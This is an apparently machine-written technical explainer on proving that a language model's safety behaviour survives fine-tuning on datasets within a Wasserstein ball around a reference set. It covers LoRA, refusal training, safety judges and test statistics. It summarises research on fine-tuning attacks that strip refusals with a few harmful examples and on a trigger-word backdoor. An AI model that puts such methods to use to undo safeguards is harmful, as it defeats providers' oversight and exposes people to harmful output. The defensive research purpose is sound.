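# Certifying that safety behaviour survives bounded shifts in fine-tuning data

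## Fine-tuning, safety behaviour and distances between datasets

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. A firm that wants a language model to answer customers or draft contracts usually fine-tunes an existing model on examples of that work rather than training one from scratch. The existing model has usually had safety training, so that it declines to help with, for instance, making a weapon. Fine-tuning can alter the parameters that produce this behaviour, and Huang, Chen and colleagues note in *RAS* (2026) that it can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends harm.

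Providers that offer a model for fine-tuning would therefore like a guarantee in advance that the model will stay safe to a stated degree after fine-tuning on any dataset close enough to a known one. A certificate is a proved guarantee of this kind. It requires a numerical measure of the safety behaviour and a measure of the distance between datasets, and most of the difficulty lies in relating the two.

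### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

A fine-tuning example z is a pair made up of a prompt x and the answer y that the model should learn to give. Both are sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes one at a time. Given everything so far, a model with parameters θ assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the desired answer, so the loss on one example is

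ℓ(θ; x, y) = − Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

An optimiser lowers the average of this loss over the dataset by taking many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss on a handful of examples.

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, noted that each new task therefore produces a complete new copy of the model, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion parameters. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that is added to them. A weight matrix W0 with d rows and k columns becomes W0 + BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. The rank of the correction, r, is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. For a square GPT-3 matrix with 12,288 rows, a rank-2 correction has about 49,000 trainable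 parameters, compared with 151 million in the matrix itself. By using rank 4 and correcting only two kinds of matrix in each layer, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

LoRA has since become the standard way to fine-tune large models, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), and individuals can use it to adapt a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The low rank of the correction limits the directions in which a matrix can move but not how far it moves, so a certificate cannot assume that the correction is small. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which LoRA shifted a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did, which is mildly encouraging, but it also cites others in which the outcome of LoRA depended more heavily on the learning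 rate, the size of each optimiser step.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, show how much such settings can matter. They trained two matched models of 400 million parameters to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, with up to 15 random seeds for each configuration. With learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. They then used the same search to choose the learning rate for each method, on only one of the models, and the gap closed. They also cite earlier work in which changing only the random seed made the scores of BERT-Large, an older model, vary with standard deviations of 6 to 10 points on small tasks. A guarantee about fine-tuning therefore has to name the whole training procedure, written A: the starting model, the loss, the optimiser, the number of steps and the seed. Given all of these,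 a dataset P determines one fine-tuned model, A(P).

### How developers train refusal

Developers also use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse harmful requests. In the supervised version, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes, they mix ordinary examples with harmful prompts whose target answer is a refusal, and minimise the loss above over the mixture. The paper cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues as finding that when refusals make up about 5% of the mixture, the model often answers about 95% of harmful prompts safely. If so few examples can teach the behaviour, it is less surprising that a modest amount of later training can disturb it.

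Large developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. Its earlier models learned to either answer or refuse a prompt, and the wording of a request could decide which they did. For example, o3 answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, then refused a blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer now scores zero however useful it is, while an answer that keeps to harmless generalities can still score well. Because current models can behave safely without refusing outright, a test of whether safety has survived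 fine-tuning should count unsafe answers rather than missing refusals.

The training method also affects how a model computes a refusal internally. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, the reasoning-based method consistently led models to compute refusals in a distinct way. Under every method, refusal had at least one of three weaknesses: it depended on a few fragile components, impaired general ability or could not be corrected by small edits. Two models with the same score on a safety test may therefore react differently to the same fine-tuning data, which is one more reason to tie any guarantee to a particular starting model.

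### Scoring safety

The quantity to protect is the unsafe rate H(θ), the share of prompts in a fixed safety test to which the model with parameters θ gives an unsafe answer. Research on attacks uses nearly the same quantity, called the attack success rate. Huang and colleagues stress that it depends on the prompts, the rule for picking each token, and the judge that labels the answers. In their measurements, they send the model harmful requests from 11 prohibited categories, always take the most probable next token, and stop after 512 tokens. The judge is a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose. Changing any of these can change H even if θ stays the same. H also doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero.

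The judge needs the most care. Simple rules, such as a search for "I'm sorry", fail on soft refusals, partial help and answers that comply after a safety preamble. The audit *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore uses two language models from different families as judges. The judge's instructions also have to specify how to classify borderline responses. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, a response that opens with a disclaimer and then provides the harmful content does not count as a refusal.

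Judges still disagree about individual answers. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compares three additional judges with the study's main one on 467 responses to harmful requests, and finds agreement on 85% to 91% of them. The defended model's overall rate of harmful compliance was steadier, staying between 1.96% and 2.82% across all four judges, but that model almost never complied. For a model that complies with a third of harmful requests, disagreement on one answer in ten could move the rate by several points. Huang and colleagues also point to audits that found judges making errors when the model under test changed, as it does in fine-tuning. Comparing H before and after fine-tuning therefore requires using the same judge throughout and checking that it still works on the new model's style of answer.

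### The Wasserstein distance

To compare datasets, one treats each as a distribution, in which every one of n examples carries the weight 1/n. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, ask the reader to picture two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan is an instruction for reshaping one pile into the other: it states how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. Moving a unit of sand from z' to z costs c(z, z'), the ground metric, which is the distance between two single training examples. The Wasserstein distance W1 is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

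W1(P, Q) = min over plans π of Σ π(z, z') · c(z, z').

For finite datasets, a plan is a table of non-negative numbers. Each row adds up to the weight of one example in Q, and each column to the weight of one example in P. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942.

As a small example, suppose that only the length of a training example's answer matters, and let the ground metric be the difference in length, counted in sentences. The reference dataset Q has three examples, with answers of 1, 4 and 11 sentences. The new dataset P also has three, with answers of 3, 7 and 10. The costs are as follows.

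| From Q to P | 3 sentences | 7 sentences | 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 sentences | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 11 sentences | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Since both datasets have three examples of equal weight, at least one optimal plan moves each example whole, so we only need to compare the six ways of pairing them. The best pairing sends 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 11 to 10, for a total distance of 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. Matching the closest examples first, 4 with 3 and 11 with 10, leaves 1 to go to 7 and gives a total of 1 + 1 + 6 = 8. The remaining four pairings give totals of 12, 14, 20 and 20. Each example has a weight of one third, so W1(P, Q) = 6/3 = 2, which means that an answer has to change by two sentences on average.

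The related distance W2 averages the squares of the distances moved and then takes the square root, so long moves count for more. The same plan is best here, and W2 is the square root of (4 + 9 + 1)/3, or about 2.16. Some papers leave out the root, so a distance they report as 4 is a W2 distance of 2. A reader comparing radii between papers has to check which convention each one uses.

Length is a poor ground metric for safety, since a cake recipe and instructions for a bomb may be equally long. The formula allows any ground metric, good or bad. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the effect of this choice by keeping two distributions fixed and changing the cost function, which changes the best plan and what counts as a good match.

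### From a distance to a bound

W1 is useful for guarantees because it limits how much any reasonably smooth quantity can differ between two datasets. Let f be a function that assigns a number to each example, such as a loss, and write E_P f for its average over P. The Lipschitz constant of f, written Lip(f), is the largest ratio of the change in f to the distance between two examples. Then

|E_P f − E_Q f| ≤ Lip(f) · W1(P, Q).

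This follows because, in any transport plan from Q to P, moving a unit of weight from z' to z changes the average of f by at most Lip(f) · c(z, z'). All the moves together turn the average over Q into the average over P, so the two averages differ by at most Lip(f) times the plan's transport cost. The bound therefore holds for the plan with the lowest cost.

In the three-example case, let f be the length of the answer. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the averages should differ by at most 2. They are 16/3 for Q and 20/3 for P, a difference of about 1.33. The difference is less than 2 because two of the moves lengthen an answer and the third shortens one, which partly cancels their effect. Nothing cancels for the function g that equals the length up to 10 sentences and falls by one for each sentence after that, so that g(11) = 9. Its Lipschitz constant is also 1, and its average is 14/3 over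 Q and 20/3 over P, a difference of exactly 2.

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) explain in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that W1(P, Q) is the largest difference in averages between P and Q that functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can produce, or at least approach. The Lipschitz constant of f times W1(P, Q) is therefore the tightest bound on the difference in f's average that can be derived from those two numbers alone. A tighter bound requires more knowledge of f.

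### Transport balls and robust optimisation

The transport ball of radius ρ around a reference distribution P0 is the set of all distributions P whose Wasserstein distance from P0 is at most ρ. The main alternative, a Kullback–Leibler ball, contains only reweightings of the examples in P0, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if P gives weight to an example that P0 lacks. A transport ball can also include distributions with new examples. For example, the two datasets above have no answer length in common, so their divergence is infinite, but their W1 distance is 2.

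New fine-tuning data nearly always consist of new examples, so a certificate needs a distance that can compare datasets with no examples in common. The W1 distance can do this, but its radius limits only the average distance that examples move, so a few examples can account for the whole shift. In a W1 ball with a radius of 2 around a dataset of 1,000 examples, every example may move by 2, or one example may move by 2,000 while the other 999 stay where they are. A guarantee for the whole ball has to cover both cases.

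Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, chooses a model by its worst expected loss over a set of distributions instead of its loss on one. With a transport ball as the set, the problem is

minimise over θ the supremum, over all P with W(P, P0) ≤ ρ, of E_P[ℓ(θ; z)].

This can be read as a game in which the modeller picks θ and an opponent who has seen θ reshapes the data within the budget ρ to make the loss as large as possible. The Lipschitz inequality limits how much the opponent can raise the loss. In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), Gao states for W1 that the worst expected loss exceeds the loss on P0 by at most ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. This bound is exact if the loss keeps its steepest slope arbitrarily far out. For a quantity with a maximum, such as a share, which cannot exceed 1, the bound can be far too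 high. A dual formula gives a tighter value by solving a separate problem for each example in P0.

DRO comes from operations research. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues traces it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal were the first to use transport balls, in a 2007 paper on investment portfolios. Pflug, Wozabal and Alois Pichler later showed that as the ball's radius grows without limit, the best portfolio divides the money equally among all available assets, regardless of past returns. If a certificate's radius is too large, the reference data may similarly have no effect on it.

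The method reached deep learning around 2017, when Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi published *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They addressed adversarial examples, inputs with imperceptible changes that cause a network to make mistakes. They replaced the fixed limit on how far the data could move with a penalty for moving it, trained on the worst-case inputs under that penalty, and obtained a computable upper bound on the worst expected loss. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual, and the guarantees covered small to moderate shifts in the data for networks with smooth losses.

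In the DRO problem, the opponent changes the data on which a given model is evaluated, so the quantity to be bounded is an average over P and the Lipschitz inequality applies to it directly. In fine-tuning, P is the data used to train the model. The fine-tuned model's unsafe rate, H(A(P)), is not an average over the examples in P, and one altered example may affect every answer the model gives. A bound on the unsafe rate therefore has to account for how the shift in the data changes the parameters, and how that change in the parameters affects the answers.

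## Stating the claim and measuring the starting point

A certificate for fine-tuning would prove this statement, the retention claim:

for every dataset P with W(P, P0) ≤ ρ, H(A(P)) ≤ τ.

The claim is that fine-tuning on any dataset in the transport ball around P0 gives a model whose unsafe rate is at most τ, the highest rate the provider will tolerate. Nobody appears to have published a proof of such a claim for a language model. Testing cannot establish it because it covers datasets that do not exist yet, but one dataset in the ball that produces a model with an unsafe rate above τ would refute it.

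### Settling the terms

The tolerance τ is a policy choice, but the starting model limits which values are sensible. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested eight chat models before fine-tuning them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests and Ministral-8B with 24.3%. A τ of 5% would make little sense for Ministral, which already exceeds it. A provider could instead limit the increase in harmful compliance. Cao and colleagues used a similar criterion, counting a model's refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

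The claim has to name the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, as well as the prompts, the judge and the rule for picking tokens. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 330 harmful instructions under two system prompts and measured unsafe rates of 5.5% and 4.5%. Such differences in setup often make published figures hard to compare. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, looked at 24 recent methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning and found that the developers of over 60% of them had used a combination of datasets that no one else had used.

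The training procedure A has to fix the number of optimiser steps rather than the number of epochs, or passes through the data, because the Wasserstein distance does not depend on the size of a dataset. If a customer uploads every example twice, each example keeps the same share of the total, so the distance to the original file is zero. But developers often set the length of training in epochs, and the doubled file then gets twice as many optimiser steps.

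The distance also ignores the order of the examples. A random seed usually determines how positions in the file are shuffled, so two files with the same examples in a different order can produce different models from the same seed. Sorting the examples in a standard way before shuffling would solve this. Without such rules, two datasets at distance zero could have different unsafe rates, and P would not determine A(P).

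### Shifting the training data

For a fixed model, the worst expected loss over a transport ball follows from the dual formula, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) gives in this form:

sup over P in the ball of E_P[ℓ(z)] = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_{z'∼P0}[ sup over z of (ℓ(z) − λ c(z, z')) ] }.

The number λ sets the penalty per unit of distance. For each reference example z', we search for the replacement z with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty for its distance from z'. These searches, together with the choice of λ, replace the search over all distributions in the ball.

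This works because the average loss is linear in P, meaning each example contributes its own loss times its weight, regardless of the other examples. Given this linearity, Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved the result for any transport cost, any reference distribution and any measurable loss, subject to a technical condition. So in principle, the result holds even though text is discrete and the loss is badly behaved.

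In the retention claim, the model changes with P, so H(A(P)) is not linear in P and the formula does not apply directly. As a toy case, suppose the training data are numbers, the trained model is their average, and the model is unsafe if the average reaches 1. If the reference data are ten zeros, changing any one of them to 5 gives a safe average of 0.5. Checking the examples one at a time would therefore miss that changing two of them to 5 raises the average to 1, which is unsafe.

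The toy case does have a certificate. The average cannot move further than the W1 distance between the datasets, so every dataset at a distance below 1 produces a safe model. The proof is easy because we know exactly how the model depends on the data. That dependence is harder to work out for a fine-tuned language model, which results from many optimiser steps, each starting from parameters that earlier examples have already changed.

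An experiment by Qi and colleagues indicates how far real fine-tuning is from linear. After they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, 91.8% of its test answers got the worst possible harmfulness score. When they mixed in 100 examples of refusals, the figure was 23.0%. If the unsafe rate were linear in the data, the equal mixture would produce the average of the rates its two halves produce separately, which is at least 45.9%. The gap is wide, although the comparison is imperfect because the mixed run also took more optimiser steps.

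Some nonlinear problems have tractable worst cases. *Variational Analysis in the Wasserstein Space* (2024) considers the average of a quantity plus a multiple of its variance, and derives a condition that any worst-case distribution in the ball must satisfy. Under this condition, how far each point moves depends on the rest of the distribution only through the quantity's average. Nobody has found such a compact summary of a fine-tuning run, although approximating the run by a single small step makes the change in H roughly linear in P again.

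### Who could use the guarantee

Companies that fine-tune models for customers have the most to gain from a certificate. Hossain and colleagues point out that such a company carries out its expensive safety training once, then implicitly assumes that refusals will survive each customer's fine-tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company controls the safety training and the fine-tuning procedure but not the data that customers upload. This is enough control for a certificate, because the company can fix A, compute the distance from each upload to P0, and apply other safeguards to uploads outside the ball.

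A developer who keeps updating one model could also use a certificate, but would need a new proof for each update or one that covers the whole series. A certificate for the first update does not carry over to the second, which starts from different parameters and therefore has a different A. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that learns a series of tasks, and sets a limit on the loss of alignment after every task, not just the last. It also draws on earlier evidence that safety is stable in a region around the aligned parameters and collapses abruptly at the region's edge. Several updates that each seemed harmless could add up to a sudden failure.

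Developers who publish a model's weights would gain little from a certificate limited to bounded shifts, because anyone can download the weights and choose both the data and the procedure. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction, with only 10 harmful examples and for less than $0.20. The provider of a fine-tuning service can reject such examples, but the publisher of open weights never sees them and would need a guarantee that holds for any data.

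For a single customer, it is usually better to fine-tune the model once the data are in hand and test the result. A test takes a few hundred prompts and measures the actual model, without the looseness of a proven bound. Qi and colleagues recommend an audit of this kind, and a provider with a certificate should still carry one out. The certificate is useful when the provider needs an answer earlier, such as before it signs a contract, pays for a training run or lets an automatic pipeline update a live product.

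A certificate also avoids the false passes that accumulate when a provider tests many models separately. Suppose a provider approves every model that gives no unsafe answers to 300 prompts. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing, so about 50 of a thousand such models would pass. A proof that covers the whole ball relies on one measurement, at P0, so the provider can use many more prompts for it.

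Testing can also miss a backdoor, and the retention claim shares this weakness. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, each with three nonsense words added to the request, and 100 ordinary examples of safe behaviour. The model's answers got the worst score on 4.2% of the plain test prompts, but on 63.3% when the same three words followed the prompts. H counts only the prompts in the test, so a certificate would miss this backdoor too, unless the ground metric placed the poisoned file outside the ball.

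### The unsafe rate after training on the reference data

The retention claim requires H(A(P0)) ≤ τ, because the reference dataset P0 is at distance zero from itself and so lies in every ball around it. If this condition fails, the claim is false at every radius. A safe starting model does not guarantee the condition, since fine-tuning on even harmless data can undo safety training.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two general collections of instructions with helpful answers, can weaken a model's safety behaviour. They wrote 30 harmful instructions for each of 11 prohibited uses, had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and counted the share that scored 5. One epoch on Alpaca raised this share from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. After Dolly, the shares were 23.9% and 12.1%. They used the officially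 recommended settings for Llama and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further.

More recently, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used the same prompts on newer models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They took three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the model as released, and the model after additional safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples, which reduced the unsafe rate to zero. They then fine-tuned every version for five epochs on 100 to 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly, with two random seeds. At their batch size of 20, full fine-tuning on 100 examples takes only 25 optimiser steps. The table gives the unsafe rates for Alpaca, in per cent, averaged over the seeds.

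| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
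| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples made every model comply with most harmful requests, and using 5,000 examples did not consistently increase compliance further. Fine-tuning on Dolly had much the same effect. Similarly, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the unsafe rate from zero to 67% in a Llama model that had learned to refuse through preference optimisation.

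The recipe for full fine-tuning was harsh, though. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, the released Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, a score so low that few customers would want the model even if it were safe. With LoRA, the scores at the same two sizes were 68.2% and 65.3%. LoRA also did less damage to safety. With a tolerance of 5%, four of the six LoRA models would pass after 100 examples, but none would after 5,000.

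Removing the examples that conflict most with safety training would probably not be enough to make P0 safe. Earlier researchers had attributed the damage to a minority of harmless-looking examples whose gradients, the parameter changes they produce in training, conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama, using sets of 100 Alpaca examples that two published methods had ranked lowest for conflict. Across three versions of the model, the first method's sets led to unsafe rates of 52.7% to 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random sets. The second method's sets led to rates of 61.8% to 70.6%, and did worse than random sets on the version with the most safety training. Avoiding conflict usually reduced the damage, but the unsafe rate stayed above 50% in every case.

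Bach and colleagues had more success when they selected examples by gradient size and trained at a lower learning rate. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly and measured how often it complied with requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions. The compliance rate rose from 3.2% before fine-tuning to 15.1% with the examples that had the largest gradients, 9.8% with random examples and 4.9% with those with gradients nearest the median in size. With that procedure and a tolerance of 5%, the last of these sets could narrowly qualify as a reference dataset.

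The subject of the data also makes a large difference. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each of five harmless datasets, using three seeds. Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 of its runs, Dolly did so in 18, and programming instructions did so in 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly changed it by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points. Data for a narrow task are therefore a more promising reference than general instructions, but a provider would still have to measure the result for its own model.

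Retention also depends on the kind of safe answer the model learned. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained models to answer harmful requests either with stock refusals or with explanations of why the particular request is harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. Llama-3-8B's unsafe rate on AdvBench rose from 41.9% to 79.8% with stock refusals, and from 35.1% to 60.6% with explanations. They interpret a stock refusal as an isolated habit, which a model learns as quickly as any other fixed sentence and loses as easily. The evidence that explanations improve retention is mixed, though. With Qwen2.5-7B, explanations gave a lower unsafe rate both before and after fine-tuning, but the rate rose by 30 points, compared with 26 for stock refusals.

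The same experiments show that a model can score well on safety initially and still become unsafe after fine-tuning. The unsafe rate of a Mistral model trained for safety through preference optimisation rose from 0.06% to 75.4% after fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples.

If a provider's reference data fail, the provider can still change A. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, further training on just 10 safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to zero, and that 50 safety examples restored safety after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Because A can be any fixed sequence of steps, it could end with such a repair stage, and the certificate would then have to cover both stages. Mixing safety examples into the main run seems to work less well. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's unsafe rate after training was 19.7%,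 compared with 31.8% without them.

### What a safety test can establish

Suppose that A(P0) gives no unsafe answers to 300 prompts. If the prompts are a random sample of the harmful requests that matter, and the true unsafe rate on those requests is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%, so the test gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. One unsafe answer would raise this upper bound to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no unsafe answers.

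If the retention claim concerns only the 300 prompts, and the model always gives the same answers, H is exactly zero. The 1% bound applies to requests outside the test and assumes random sampling, which is doubtful for a list that researchers wrote by hand with equal numbers in each category.

This margin uses up part of the tolerance. Let U be the upper bound on H(A(P0)), and let Δ(ρ) be a proved limit on how far the unsafe rate can rise above H(A(P0)) within the ball. The retention claim follows if

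U + Δ(ρ) ≤ τ.

A perfect result on 300 prompts leaves almost no margin for the shift in the data when τ = 1%, and a margin of 4 percentage points when τ = 5%.

Judge error takes up some of the tolerance as well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity and specificity. For a safety test, the sensitivity s is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags, and the specificity q is the share of safe answers that it lets through. If the true unsafe rate is h, the judge will on average flag a share

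r = s·h + (1 − q)(1 − h),

which one can solve for h to correct the raw figure. With a true rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the judge flags 2.9% of answers, most of them wrongly.

Even when the judge flags nothing, it may have missed unsafe answers. If it catches 90% of them, a sensitivity of 90%, the upper bound rises from 0.99% to 1.1%. But the sensitivity is itself an estimate. If human reviewers had found 50 unsafe answers and the judge had flagged 45 of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 80%, which would put the bound at 1.2%. The 0.99% bound and the 80% sensitivity each have a 5% chance of being too optimistic, so the combined bound holds with 90% confidence.

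This check should use answers from fine-tuned models. Cao and colleagues found that their two judges agreed on 98.7% of answers after LoRA but on 93.3% after full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had several judges score the same answers from Llama-3-8B. Llama-Guard flagged 92.5% of answers from the model without safety training and 44.6% from the safety-trained version with stock refusals. StrongREJECT, which also grades how convincing and specific a harmful answer is, gave average scores of 0.261 and 0.290 respectively, so the safety-trained version looked slightly worse. A claim could therefore hold under one of these judges and fail under the other.

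Repeating a test on the same model can also change the result. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, switched between refusal and compliance across five runs, even when the model always picked the most probable next token. Rounding differences on graphics processors and inconsistent judging probably explain this. At a temperature of 1, which makes the choice of token more random, 12% to 24% of prompts switched. Defining H as an average over repeated answers is therefore safer.

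The training seed matters more. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five runs of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, using the same data and settings, gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. Cao and colleagues found that the three seeds for a given model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of their 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds raised harmful compliance by 10 points or more and others did not.

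A provider could try to make the retention claim for all seeds, but checking even the starting point would take many training runs. If five random seeds all stay within the tolerance, the provider can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 45% of seeds would exceed it. Bringing that figure below 5% takes 59 training runs without a failure. Naming one seed in A and deploying the model it produces requires far less training, but the certificate then covers no other run.

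## Choosing how to measure the distance between two training examples

The ground metric c determines which datasets lie in the transport ball. If c assigns a small distance between a harmful example and a harmless one, even a small ball will contain harmful datasets, so the retention claim will be false and cannot be proved.

### The test a ground metric must pass

Suppose a provider moves a small share ε of the reference data's weight from one example, z', to another, z. The unsafe rate after training changes by roughly ε(φ(z) − φ(z')), where φ(z) is the effect on the unsafe rate per unit of weight on z. (This assumes an unsafe rate that varies smoothly, such as an average over many sampled answers.) A ground metric passes the test if some reasonably small number L satisfies

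|φ(z) − φ(z')| ≤ L · c(z, z')

for every reference example z' and every possible example z. In other words, examples that are close must have similar effects on safety when a model trains on them. For small shifts in the data, the Lipschitz inequality then limits the rise in the unsafe rate to about L times the W1 distance. Larger shifts need a stronger argument, because φ itself changes with the data.

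A metric can also be too conservative. If it assigns a large distance to every pair of different examples, the inequality holds easily, but the ball contains hardly any datasets that a customer would use.

One test case is the prompt "How do I forge a prescription?" with the refusal "I can't help you forge a prescription." Changing one word gives a compliant answer, "I can help you forge a prescription." A real compliant answer would go on to list the steps, but the opening matters because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as shown in earlier work cited in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). A third answer, "Sorry, I won't explain that," is a refusal in different words.

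The refusal and the compliant answer have opposite effects in training. Suppose that after "I", the model chooses "can't" with probability 90% and "can" with probability 10%, and that it computes these probabilities from one adjustable score per word. One gradient step of size 1 on the refusal lowers the probability of "can" to 8.3%, while the same step on the compliant answer raises it to 40.2%. A good metric should therefore put these two answers far apart and the two refusals close together.

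### Comparing the text itself

The simplest candidate is the discrete metric, which is 0 for identical examples and 1 for any others. The cheapest transport plan then leaves in place all the weight that two datasets share and moves the rest at a cost of 1 per unit, so

W1(P, Q) = 1 − Σ_z min(P(z), Q(z)) = ½ Σ_z |P(z) − Q(z)|.

Total variation is the share of probability mass that differs between two datasets. Replacing 10 examples in a file of 1,000 gives a distance of 0.01, whatever the new examples contain. Computing the distance takes one pass through both files and doesn't require running a model.

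The discrete metric passes the test, with L equal to the difference between the largest and smallest effects an example can have, but it is too conservative. In the test case, all three answers are at distance 1 from one another. Two files with no examples in common are also at distance 1, the maximum, so a ball that includes one entirely new file includes every file. The metric suits customers who edit a few rows of a known dataset, but most customers bring new data.

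Edit distance is finer. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other, then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + [u_i ≠ v_j] },

where the last bracket is 1 if the two words differ and 0 if they match. Two examples of 500 words each require a table of 250,000 entries, and comparing every pair from two files of 10,000 examples requires 100 million such tables.

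In the test case, edit distance ranks the examples in the wrong order. The refusal is one word away from the compliant answer and seven words away from the other refusal. Harmless examples can also be close to the compliant one. The question "How do I fill a prescription?" with the answer "I can help you fill a prescription" becomes the compliant example after two word substitutions. L would have to be large enough to allow a complete reversal of the effect for each word changed, so the certified radius would be a small fraction of a word per example.

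### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, such that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Writing e(z) for the embedding of an example, the usual cost is the cosine distance

c(z, z') = 1 − e(z)·e(z') / (‖e(z)‖ ‖e(z')‖).

This takes much less compute than edit distance. Each example needs one pass through the embedding model, and each comparison is a single inner product. The cosine distance breaks the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour never be shorter than the direct route. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two 45-degree steps are 0.29 each, or about 0.59 in total, while the direct distance is 1. The Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to length 1 satisfies the inequality.

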